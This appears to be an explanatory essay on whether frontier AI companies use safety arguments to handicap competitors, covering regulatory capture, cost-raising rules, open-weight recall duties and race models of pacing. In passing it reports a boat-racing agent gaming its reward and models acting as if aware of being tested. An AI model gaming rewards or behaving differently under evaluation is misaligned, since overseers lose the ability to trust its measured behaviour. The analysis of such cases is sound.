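# Safety arguments as a means of slowing rivals in frontier AI

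## The accusation and what it would take to prove it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, computing power and staff, and some also warn governments that the technology is dangerous. A safety rule that binds every developer can burden some more than others. So when a developer asks for such a rule, its competitors have reason to wonder whether it wants to protect the public or to slow them down. Governments face the same suspicion when they propose limits to their rivals. The argument is old in the study of regulation, and in October 2025 it became a public quarrel between the White House and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

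### The exchange of October 2025

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) prompted the accusation. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave it as a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October. Clark described current AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He pointed to Anthropic's tests of its newest model, which at times acted as though it knew it was a tool, and to AI systems that had begun to write parts of the code for their successors. His oldest example was from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were at OpenAI and trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to steer the boat in circles around a barrel that gave points, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark sees the same problem in language models that pursue a badly specified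 reward.

Clark's speech called for disclosure. He said the public should force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products for harm to mental health, and publish details about systems whose goals diverge from their makers'. He did not call for a licence, a cap on computing power or a pause. A suspicious reader could still point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

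David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was still making the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thinks fear of AI leads the government to write strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which pushes startups and freely available models out of the market.

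Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. He compared such rules to food and medicine labels. The dispute seems to have grown out of a California law, Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic was the only major AI company to support publicly before it passed.

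A week later the chief executive replied at length. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, wrote that the law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, and that startups are among its most important customers, so that harming them would make no sense. (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) wrote of a "profit threshold", which is a different thing: a company with large sales and no profit falls under the law.)

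The exemption is a good answer to the charge that the law burdens small startups. It is a weaker answer to the broader charge, because it doesn't address how the law affects rivals above the threshold or companies about to cross it. Anthropic was far above the threshold and took on the same duties. Sacks was not a disinterested judge, since venture capitalists make their money by funding startups.

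### The market they were arguing about

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They keep their best models closed, meaning customers pay to use them over the internet but never receive the models themselves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu make most of the strongest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that, in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

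Open-weight models compete mainly on price. A September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by the Japanese outlet @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, put the cost of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and a third of that of Claude Fable 5. RedMonk also cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, where Chinese models' share of companies' usage rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is one marketplace, and its data exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about the market as a whole. But the threat to the closed developers' income looks real. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

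The low price of open models matters more because they are only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then.

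These numbers may well understate how far open models lag. As Raschka notes, closed developers may have had equally good models in private before they released them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that outside hosts may run open models badly, which would inflate the gap on private tests. The lag also depends on the task. *Open-weight models*, a dated list of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of four months for general capability in the first part of 2026 and six to seven months for cyber tasks in October. The nine months that Tom's Hardware gave for Chinese models is a projection of the effect that export controls and tighter security might have.

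So a closed developer leads much cheaper competitors by about three to seven months. The details of a rule therefore matter a great deal to both sides, because a rule that delays the closed developer's releases by a few months could erase most of that lead, while one that open-weight developers cannot meet could make it permanent.

### Capture in both directions

Economists call a firm already established in a market an incumbent, and a firm trying to enter or grow in it an entrant. In AI, which label fits a firm can change quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months before Amodei's statement. Entrants can also be large, as Amazon was when it joined the open-weight developers.

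An incumbent can gain an advantage by making it more expensive for competitors to do business instead of improving its own product. This is called raising rivals' costs. If a law requires an audit that costs every developer $5 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of that, while one with $50 million pays 10%. A coverage threshold can spare the smallest firms this burden by applying the law only above a set level of revenue, spending or computing power.

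Regulatory capture is a wider idea, which Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly bends away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article shaped the field, was thinking mostly of stricter rules, which established firms obtain to keep newcomers out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's idea to AI. He argues that laws written for a particular technology concentrate benefits in a few large firms and spread the costs thinly over everyone else, so the large firms have more reason to organise and end up shaping the rules. His argument describes a general tendency and gives no evidence about any particular company or bill.

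Capture can also weaken rules. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms get a rule softened, left unenforced or overridden. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for example, critics accused the US offshore drilling regulator of having been a rubber stamp for BP. Another route is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Federal banking agencies used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to free national banks from state mortgage laws. Carpenter and Moss think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned weakened rules. They suggest this is because a whole industry can agree to ask for lower costs, whereas an entry barrier sets some of its firms against others. In the closing chapter of the same volume, they write that the old picture of incumbents inevitably securing barriers to entry has become hard to reconcile with the facts.

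AI companies face accusations of exaggerating danger to get strict rules and of playing it down to avoid rules. Sacks accuses Anthropic of the first. Clark made the second accusation in his speech, when he said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. Both accusations could be true, of different companies.

### Three questions that the quarrel runs together

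Whether a warning is true, why someone gives it, and whom the proposed rule would burden are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Cotton dust damages workers' lungs, and the American workplace safety agency set a limit on it. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who observed in 1992 that the large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they liked the barrier this expense created for newcomers. If a large mill warned about dust only to preserve that barrier, its warning would be self-interested but still true. Small mills would still have to pay for new equipment if a doctor had campaigned for the same limit purely for the workers' sake.

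Much of the commentary in October 2025 mistakenly treated sincerity as the thing to prove. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is a reporter's impression, and it bears only on motive. The same article cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but still held that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Shapira objected that Anthropic makes it respectable to build AI at all, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

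### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss wrote their book because they thought that people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

- a statement of what the public interest requires, definite enough for someone to show that it is mistaken;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

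Showing that a firm benefits from a safety rule does not prove that it argued for the rule to slow its rivals. Stigler advised scholars to infer a law's purpose from its winners and losers. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every policy moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A firm can gain by coincidence, by an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Showing that the firm had a motive to slow its rivals is not enough either, because nearly every firm has one.

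Even a frank document may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records one interested party's prediction, and that someone would still have to show what the commission went on to do.

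To meet this standard, Sacks would have to say what a good law on frontier AI would contain, show that California's law departs from it in Anthropic's favour, and show that Anthropic knowingly worked for that departure and got it. Carpenter and Moss find capture only where the industry, or part of it, actively and knowingly pushes regulation away from the public interest. A company that honestly believes its proposal serves the public does not meet their definition, even if it is wrong and its rivals suffer. Those rivals could still legitimately complain about the rule's effects.

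The public interest is the hardest part to determine in the case of AI, because it depends on whether the warnings are true. A duty to publish safety protocols is a small burden if advanced AI carries a serious risk of disaster, but even a light duty may be wasteful if it does not. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed as one measure of the public interest. That works when an agency strays from its statute, but not when, as here, a company is accused of bending the statute itself.

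Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real cases, since firms rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. Capture also comes in degrees. In what they call weak capture, an industry's influence makes a rule worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. So even full proof against Anthropic would not show that California should repeal its law.

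No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Economic models can identify when a firm would profit from a costly rule it asks for, which gives it a possible motive. Measurements of how past regulation affected competition show who bore the costs, but not what anyone intended. Lobbying records and draft bills document action, and sometimes show whether a company asked for the clause that hurts its rivals. A company's sacrifices are evidence about its sincerity, as are interviews, though anyone can claim good motives in an interview. Text analyses and experiments can show how people use and receive safety arguments. Old cases with open archives come closest to covering intent, action and effect together, but they concern other industries. Evidence about motives can't settle whether the warnings about AI are true, which is a question for research on AI systems. The United States and China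 have no common regulator to capture, so the test applies to their rivalry only by analogy, using each government's own account of the public interest for its side.

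## Why a firm may want a rule that costs it money

A firm's profit depends on its competitors' costs as well as its own, so a safety rule that costs the firm money can still leave it richer if the rule costs its competitors enough. Asking for such a rule looks sincere because the firm is offering to pay part of the cost.

### What industries want from government

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, and the government designs and runs it mostly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. An industry may want cash, control over the entry of new competitors, action against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or help with fixing prices. Cash is often a poor choice because it attracts new firms that take a share. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost buyers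 about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

Stigler's study of truck weights is closer to the dispute about AI, because the rule had a respectable public purpose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damage roads, but trucks were also taking short-haul freight away from the railroads. Road damage can't explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

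Stigler then compared the limits across states and found that they tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks threatened the railroads less. These three factors account for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality is too weak to distinguish from chance. The limits therefore seem to have reflected concern for the roads, the farmers' influence and the railroads' interests.

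The general theory is broader than this evidence can support. An assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, and Stigler himself conceded that his statistics on the licensing of eleven occupations were not robust. He also noticed that the smallest refiners received oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, while the largest received only 3.8%, which fits badly with the picture of large incumbents writing the rules. Small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them.

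In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and showed why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. A bigger transfer to the industry provokes more opposition, which takes resources to quiet. An official who needs political support will stop when another dollar for the industry would lose as much support among its customers as it gains among producers. Most laws should therefore contain something for several groups. Peltzman later pointed out, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large drug companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones.

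### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was evil. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), used this example to explain why regulation often has both moral and commercial backers. He had seen regulation firsthand as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. He wrote that industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day 5093*, 2025). A carefully built regulation can give them this while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

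The two groups don't need to like each other or even meet. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers have money to spend. A politician who supports the ban pleases both, so the theory predicts more regulation than either group could get alone.

An essay by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the large AI developers as the bootleggers. The essay accepts that many advocates are sincere. It attributes the developers' motive to strong competition, citing a technical lead that has passed back and forth among five or six companies and a fall of about 80% in quality-adjusted prices since 2023. It concludes that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied directly for favourable laws.

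This is decent evidence that large developers would like some relief from competition, but not that any of them has sought it through a safety rule. The essay doesn't examine any particular company's conduct. Its conclusion also leaves out whatever the Baptists were right about. If drink was ruining families, closing the shops on Sunday did some good even though bootleggers profited.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Yandle's bootlegger lets the Baptist argue for the ban in public, and he pays nothing under it because he ignores it. Sacks accuses Anthropic of being both Baptist and bootlegger, but Anthropic has to obey the law it supported. The accusation therefore needs an explanation of how a firm can gain from a rule that also costs it money.

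### Raising a rival's costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) and *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explain how a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs also rise. The papers were about competition law, where the usual concern was a firm that sells below cost until its competitors go bankrupt. That plan is risky because the losses come first and the later profits may never arrive. A firm that raises its competitors' costs, for example through a mandatory product standard, can profit immediately. The competitors don't have to leave the market, because the price goes up if they just sell less. The firm comes out ahead if the price it can get for the amount it sold before rises by more than its own average cost.

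In a simple example, two firms, a leader and a rival, sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. (Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who analysed it in 1838.) Each unit costs either firm 10 to make. Each firm then produces 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total.

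Suppose a safety rule adds 2 to the leader's unit cost and 10 to the rival's. The leader produces 32 and the rival 24. The price rises to 44 and the leader earns 1,024, 124 more than before the rule, while the rival's profit falls to 576. The table compares this with a rule that costs both firms the same and with one the rival can't meet.

| Effect of the rule | Leader's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Leader earns | Rival earns | Price |
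|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 | 900 | 900 | 40 |
| Adds 2 for each firm | 12 | 12 | 860 | 860 | 41.3 |
| Adds 2 for the leader, 10 for the rival | 12 | 20 | 1,024 | 576 | 44 |
| Adds 2 for the leader, stops the rival from selling | 12 | – | 1,936 | 0 | 56 |

To find the general condition, call the leader's unit cost c₁ and its output q₁, and the rival's c₂ and q₂. The leader's profit is (100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) × q₁. For any given output of the rival, this is highest when

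q₁ = (100 − c₁ − q₂) / 2.

The same holds for the rival with the subscripts swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3,

and the leader's profit is q₁ squared. If a rule adds a to the leader's cost and b to the rival's, the leader's output changes by (b − 2a)/3. So the leader gains exactly when b is more than 2a, that is, when the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice its own.

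The factor of two arises because the rival cuts its output by half of its extra cost per unit. Suppose the leader kept its output at 30. The rival, now paying 10 more per unit, would cut its output by 5, and the price would rise by 5. The leader's own cost has risen by only 2 per unit, so it would come out ahead, as Salop and Scheffman's condition predicts.

The factor depends on how the firms compete. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a version of the output formula for any number of firms and for differing products. The formula includes a measure of how easily customers can replace one product with another, which runs from 0 (not at all) towards 1 (perfectly). With two firms, b must exceed 2a divided by this measure for the leader to gain. If the measure is one half, the rival's cost must rise by more than four times as much as the leader's. Fiercer competition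 lowers the factor. If two firms sell identical products and compete by undercutting each other's prices, any gap in costs is enough for the leader to gain, because both earned nothing before the rule.

Whether the leader gains also depends on how many rivals pay the higher cost. If products are identical and three rivals each pay b while every other firm, including the leader, pays a, the leader gains when b is more than a third larger than a.

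Consumers lose in the two-firm example, since they buy 56 units instead of 60 and pay more for each. The firms' combined profit falls too, from 1,800 to 1,600, which fits Carpenter and Moss's remark that a barrier sets some firms in an industry against others. But the example leaves out the rule's benefit to the public, such as fewer accidents.

### When a fixed cost drives a competitor out

Some compliance costs, such as the fee for an audit, barely depend on sales. A fixed cost like this doesn't change how much a firm wants to produce while it stays in business, so it can't help a competitor in the way just described. But it can help a competitor by making the weakest firm leave the market.

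In the same market, with three firms that each have a unit cost of 10, the price is 32.5, and each firm produces 22.5 and earns 506.25 a year. The third firm also has to pay 250 a year to stay in business, perhaps as interest on a loan, so it keeps 256.25.

Now the government requires a safety audit that costs every firm 300 a year. The third firm would lose 43.75 a year if it stayed, so it leaves. The price returns to 40, and the other two firms each earn 900 before paying for the audit and 600 after. That is 93.75 more than each earned before the rule, so both have a reason to ask for the rule.

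If the law exempts the third firm, that firm stays in the market. The other two still pay 300 each, so each earns only 206.25. Each now loses 300 from the law instead of gaining 93.75, so if they cared only about profit, they would oppose the law they had wanted.

The audit's cost also has to fall within a fairly narrow range for the surviving firms to gain. Below 256.25, the third firm stays and everyone is worse off. If the cost is above 393.75, the third firm leaves, but the survivors pay more for the audit than they gain from the third firm's exit. A firm that wanted to use a fixed cost against a small competitor would need to know that competitor's finances rather well.

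Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption in California's law. A company that hoped to drive out startups through compliance costs should have opposed the exemption. It might have accepted one to get the law passed, as Peltzman's theory allows, but it would have had less reason to propose one.

### Recalling a model after its release

The largest differences in cost between AI developers come from how they distribute their models, and these differences are clearest under a duty to recall or shut down a dangerous model. A closed developer keeps its model on computers that it controls or rents, so it can switch off a dangerous model for every customer. It loses the income from that model, but the shutdown isn't technically hard.

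The developer of an open-weight model can take the files off its own website, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded or the altered versions they have made, however much it spends. If a law requires all developers to be able to recall every copy, they can comply only by not publishing the weights. For an open-weight developer, such a law comes close to the case in the last row of the table, where the leader's profit more than doubles.

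Still, a closed developer may have a good reason to ask for such a rule. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it, but nobody can do the same for published weights. This is why the rule is so expensive for open-weight developers, and it is also the main safety argument for the rule. A developer could write the same clause because it believes the danger is serious or because it wants to get rid of cheap competitors.

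A small change in a rule's wording can shift the burden from one kind of developer to another. If the duty covers only copies under the developer's control, an open-weight developer has few obligations after publishing its model, and the closed developer bears nearly all of the cost. A duty to monitor for misuse raises a similar problem, because a closed developer can see what its customers ask for, while an open-weight developer can't see how its model is used on other people's machines. A duty to test before release falls more evenly, since both kinds of developer still have sole possession of their models at that point.

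How much closed developers gain also depends on whether the law covers their competitors. If American law stopped American companies from publishing weights while customers could still download Chinese models, closed developers would have fewer competitors but would still face the cheapest ones.

### When a safety standard helps the firms it binds

So far the leader has gained at a rival's expense, but a costly rule can also leave every firm better off, for instance by making customers more willing to buy. In the two-firm market, suppose a rule adds 2 to both firms' unit costs, but customers trust the product more and will pay 5 more per unit at any given quantity. Each firm then earns 961 instead of 900. Both would support the rule without trying to hurt each other.

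Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found another way for both firms to gain. In their model, an upstream firm builds a general AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A downstream firm then adapts it to a particular use, and can add safety but can't remove any. The firms bargain in advance over how to split the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. The cost of adding safety grows with the square of the amount added, so each further step costs more than the last.

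In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's level of safety, and the two firms split it equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires at least 0.5 from the upstream firm and at least 1 in the finished product, each firm adds 0.5, which doubles the product's safety and raises each firm's earnings by a third, to 0.25.

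The firms couldn't have done this by agreement. Once the upstream firm has added 0.5, the downstream firm earns the most by adding only 0.25. It then earns 0.3125, and the upstream firm earns 0.125, less than it would have earned without trying to cooperate. The upstream firm can foresee this, so it won't add 0.5 in return for a mere promise that the downstream firm will add more. The regulation makes the promise binding, which is why both firms might ask for it. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both firms get some of the revenue, floors set slightly above the unregulated levels leave both better off.

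In the same model, a weak rule in the wrong place can backfire. Suppose the regulator requires 0.49 in the finished product and nothing from the upstream firm. The product would reach 0.5 without any rule, but now the downstream firm has to bring it up to 0.49 however little the upstream firm has done. If they still split the revenue equally, the upstream firm does best by adding nothing. It earns 0.245, and the downstream firm, which pays for all of the safety, keeps about 0.005.

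In the worked example, the firms choose the revenue split that maximizes their combined earnings under the rule. The upstream firm takes about 88% of the revenue and earns 0.37, almost twice what it earned without regulation, while the downstream firm earns nothing. The product's safety level ends up at 0.49 under either split. The loss of safety in these examples is tiny, but the shift in income is large. Only a weak rule, with a floor below the unregulated level, can make the product less safe.

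An upstream developer could therefore gain by urging governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. That is nearly the opposite of what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing, and it would fit Carpenter and Moss's idea of capture through weak rules better than the traditional idea of capture through barriers to entry.

Tsoy's model has one upstream provider and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, and each agency then bargains over the fee it will pay. The agencies may then add their own safety training, after which they compete for customers in the same way as the two firms above. Accidents cost the agencies money, and more training data makes accidents rarer, though each addition helps less than the last.

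Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees give it only part of what its spending is worth to the agencies. Requiring the provider to spend a moderate minimum on safety can therefore raise the combined profit of everyone in the chain, at least while the agencies are also spending on safety. The benefit goes to the agencies. The provider had already chosen its most profitable level of spending, so a minimum that forces it to spend more must reduce its profit. If the minimum is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

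In this model, a minimum standard never lowers safety. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues used a simpler cost function and did not model competition and bargaining directly. Weak rules therefore do not always backfire, and the possibility has to be checked for in each market.

In an appendix, Tsoy adds open-weight models to the market. Agencies that could switch to one can bargain for a lower fee, but the provider's spending on safety doesn't change. A closed provider would therefore earn more if open-weight models disappeared, and its own model would be no safer. But agencies that do switch generally end up with less safety training in total, because they lose the provider's contribution. Even in this simple setting, a closed provider has both a commercial and a safety argument against open weights.

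Both models leave out much of the dispute. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay for safety, and Tsoy assumes identical downstream firms and perfect enforcement. Tsoy's model also covers only ordinary errors. It excludes the catastrophic risks that frontier developers mostly warn about, which change the calculation when one developer's haste endangers all of them. Most importantly, neither paper's main model has two frontier developers competing with each other. The papers can't show that a developer's support for regulation is innocent, but they do show that support alone is weak evidence of capture, because a firm can gain from a rule without any rival losing.

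### What the details of a proposal reveal

A developer's positions on particular clauses reveal more about its motives than its general support for regulation does, because different motives predict different positions. A developer that wants to drive out small competitors should oppose exempting them. One that wants to hurt open-weight developers should insist that a duty to recall models include copies nobody can recall, and should lose interest if the duty covers only copies that a model's developer controls. One that wants a binding promise from its business partners should accept a strict standard for itself as long as they face one too.

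Laufer and colleagues' model provides another way to check whether a firm wants a rule for profit. The upstream firm earns 0.25 when strict standards bind both firms and 0.37 when a weak standard binds only the downstream firm, so if it cared only about profit, it would choose the weak rule. By these figures, a model developer that asks for a strict standard on its own models, when it could have had a weak one on its customers, is giving up money. It may expect to profit in some other way, such as by harming a rival, but its accusers would then have to say which rival and how much the rule adds to that rival's costs.

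## Who gains from a slowdown in a race

The models so far leave out the risk that one developer's speed causes a disaster for every developer. This shared risk changes who gains from a slowdown, and under some conditions a developer will be willing to slow its own work.

### The first race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They assumed that the first advanced AI would be so powerful that every team badly wants to finish first, and that a team can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Each team picks the level of precaution that suits it best, given what the others do. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other, presumably because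 a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners.

The teams in the model choose only once, so they can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. The model therefore can't show whether a slowdown would last.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Shortly after Amodei called for pacing in an essay, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them.

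Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause (0) to full speed (1). Its capability is the total of its progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm gets further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the risk until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous model still exists.

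A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

In the model, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The model has no research costs.

Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard compares with the growth they would give up by slowing down. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant rate λ whenever the leading model is above the threshold. If two equally capable firms race forever, their profits grow at the rate α − β. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is then worth

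1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

If both stay exactly on the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they face no hazard, so each unit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is therefore worth more than racing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that is ahead may even gain by slowing down alone. While its rival is still behind, keeping to the threshold costs the leader (1 − g)α in growth and spares it the hazard λ. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a spell of pacing pays even against a rival that never slows down. The two cutoffs give three regions:

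- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Permanent pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by breaking away.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing can each last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but racing by both firms can't, since a leader would slow down whatever its rival did.

If α is 1 and β and g are both 0.5, the cutoffs are hazard rates of 0.25 and 0.5. Over the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability, these rates give a 22% and a 39% chance of disaster.

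Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level and then races again. The slowdown provides a short period of safety, but the firm loses its lead and, against a rival that races throughout, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If safety work is far behind, the leader races forever, because by waiting it would give up too much growth and be exposed to the hazard for too long. If safety work is less far behind, the leader waits while the follower catches up, and then they advance together. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. A higher hazard and more patient firms also help.

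### Progress that a rival cannot see

Developers often have better models in private than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden for a fixed period before deployment. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails for any delay if the hazard is low, but can last even with a long delay if the hazard is high enough. At intermediate hazard levels, it lasts only if the delay is short enough.

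Suppose α, β and g are the same, the hazard is constant, the discount rate is 1, and a unit of capability takes a year at full speed. Pacing then survives a delay of up to about 13.5 months at a hazard of 0.4, but only about 3.5 months at a hazard of 0.3.

Transparency therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it made matters worse in Armstrong and colleagues', where teams could use what they learned only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a broken promise by racing, and the sooner they discover it, the less a firm gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could commit to revealing their internal progress by letting in outside evaluators, such as the research group METR. A developer that invites them in makes it harder for itself to cheat, which someone who only wanted to slow a rival would be reluctant to do.

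One weakness of this result is that it assumes a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If models are also dangerous before deployment, a developer that keeps one secret hides the danger as well as its lead.

### A leader and a follower

Most of these results assume the firms start level, but the accusation against frontier developers is about a leader. The profit formula can show what a leader stands to gain. This example keeps α at 1 and β at 0.5, gives the leader a capability of 2 and the follower 1, and leaves out the hazard for now. The table shows what each firm earns depending on which firms advance by one unit.

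| Who advances | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.48 | 1.00 |
| Both | 7.39 | 1.65 |
| Only the leader | 12.18 | 0.61 |
| Only the follower | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The leader and the follower each always want the other stopped. Stopping the follower raises the leader's profit from 7.39 to 12.18 if the leader advances, and from 2.72 to 4.48 if it stands still.

A freeze on both firms, by contrast, would leave the leader with a profit of 4.48 instead of 7.39, a loss of 39%, and the follower would lose the same proportion. If standing still is safe, each firm, whether ahead or behind, prefers the freeze only when advancing together carries more than a 39% chance of disaster. By this formula, a leader that didn't believe in the danger would have no financial reason to ask for a common freeze.

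A cap on capability is worse for the leader than a freeze. Suppose a rule forbids any model above level 2. The rule applies to both firms, but the follower can still advance to level 2, and each firm then earns 2.72. The leader would prefer the cap only if it believed that continuing to race carried at least a 63% chance of disaster, while the follower gains from the cap even if there is no danger. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model works much like this cap, since the leader waits at the threshold while its rival catches up. A law that covers only the most capable models can have a similar effect.

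Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its form. A rule that the leader can meet but the follower can't, such as a duty to recall published weights, gives the leader 12.18 (third row). A developer's opponents have more reason to look for that kind of rule than for a general call to slow down.

### When the best model takes the whole market

The formula assumes that the follower still earns something and that two firms advancing at full speed stay the same distance apart. If neither assumption holds, a leader can want a freeze on both firms even when there is no hazard.

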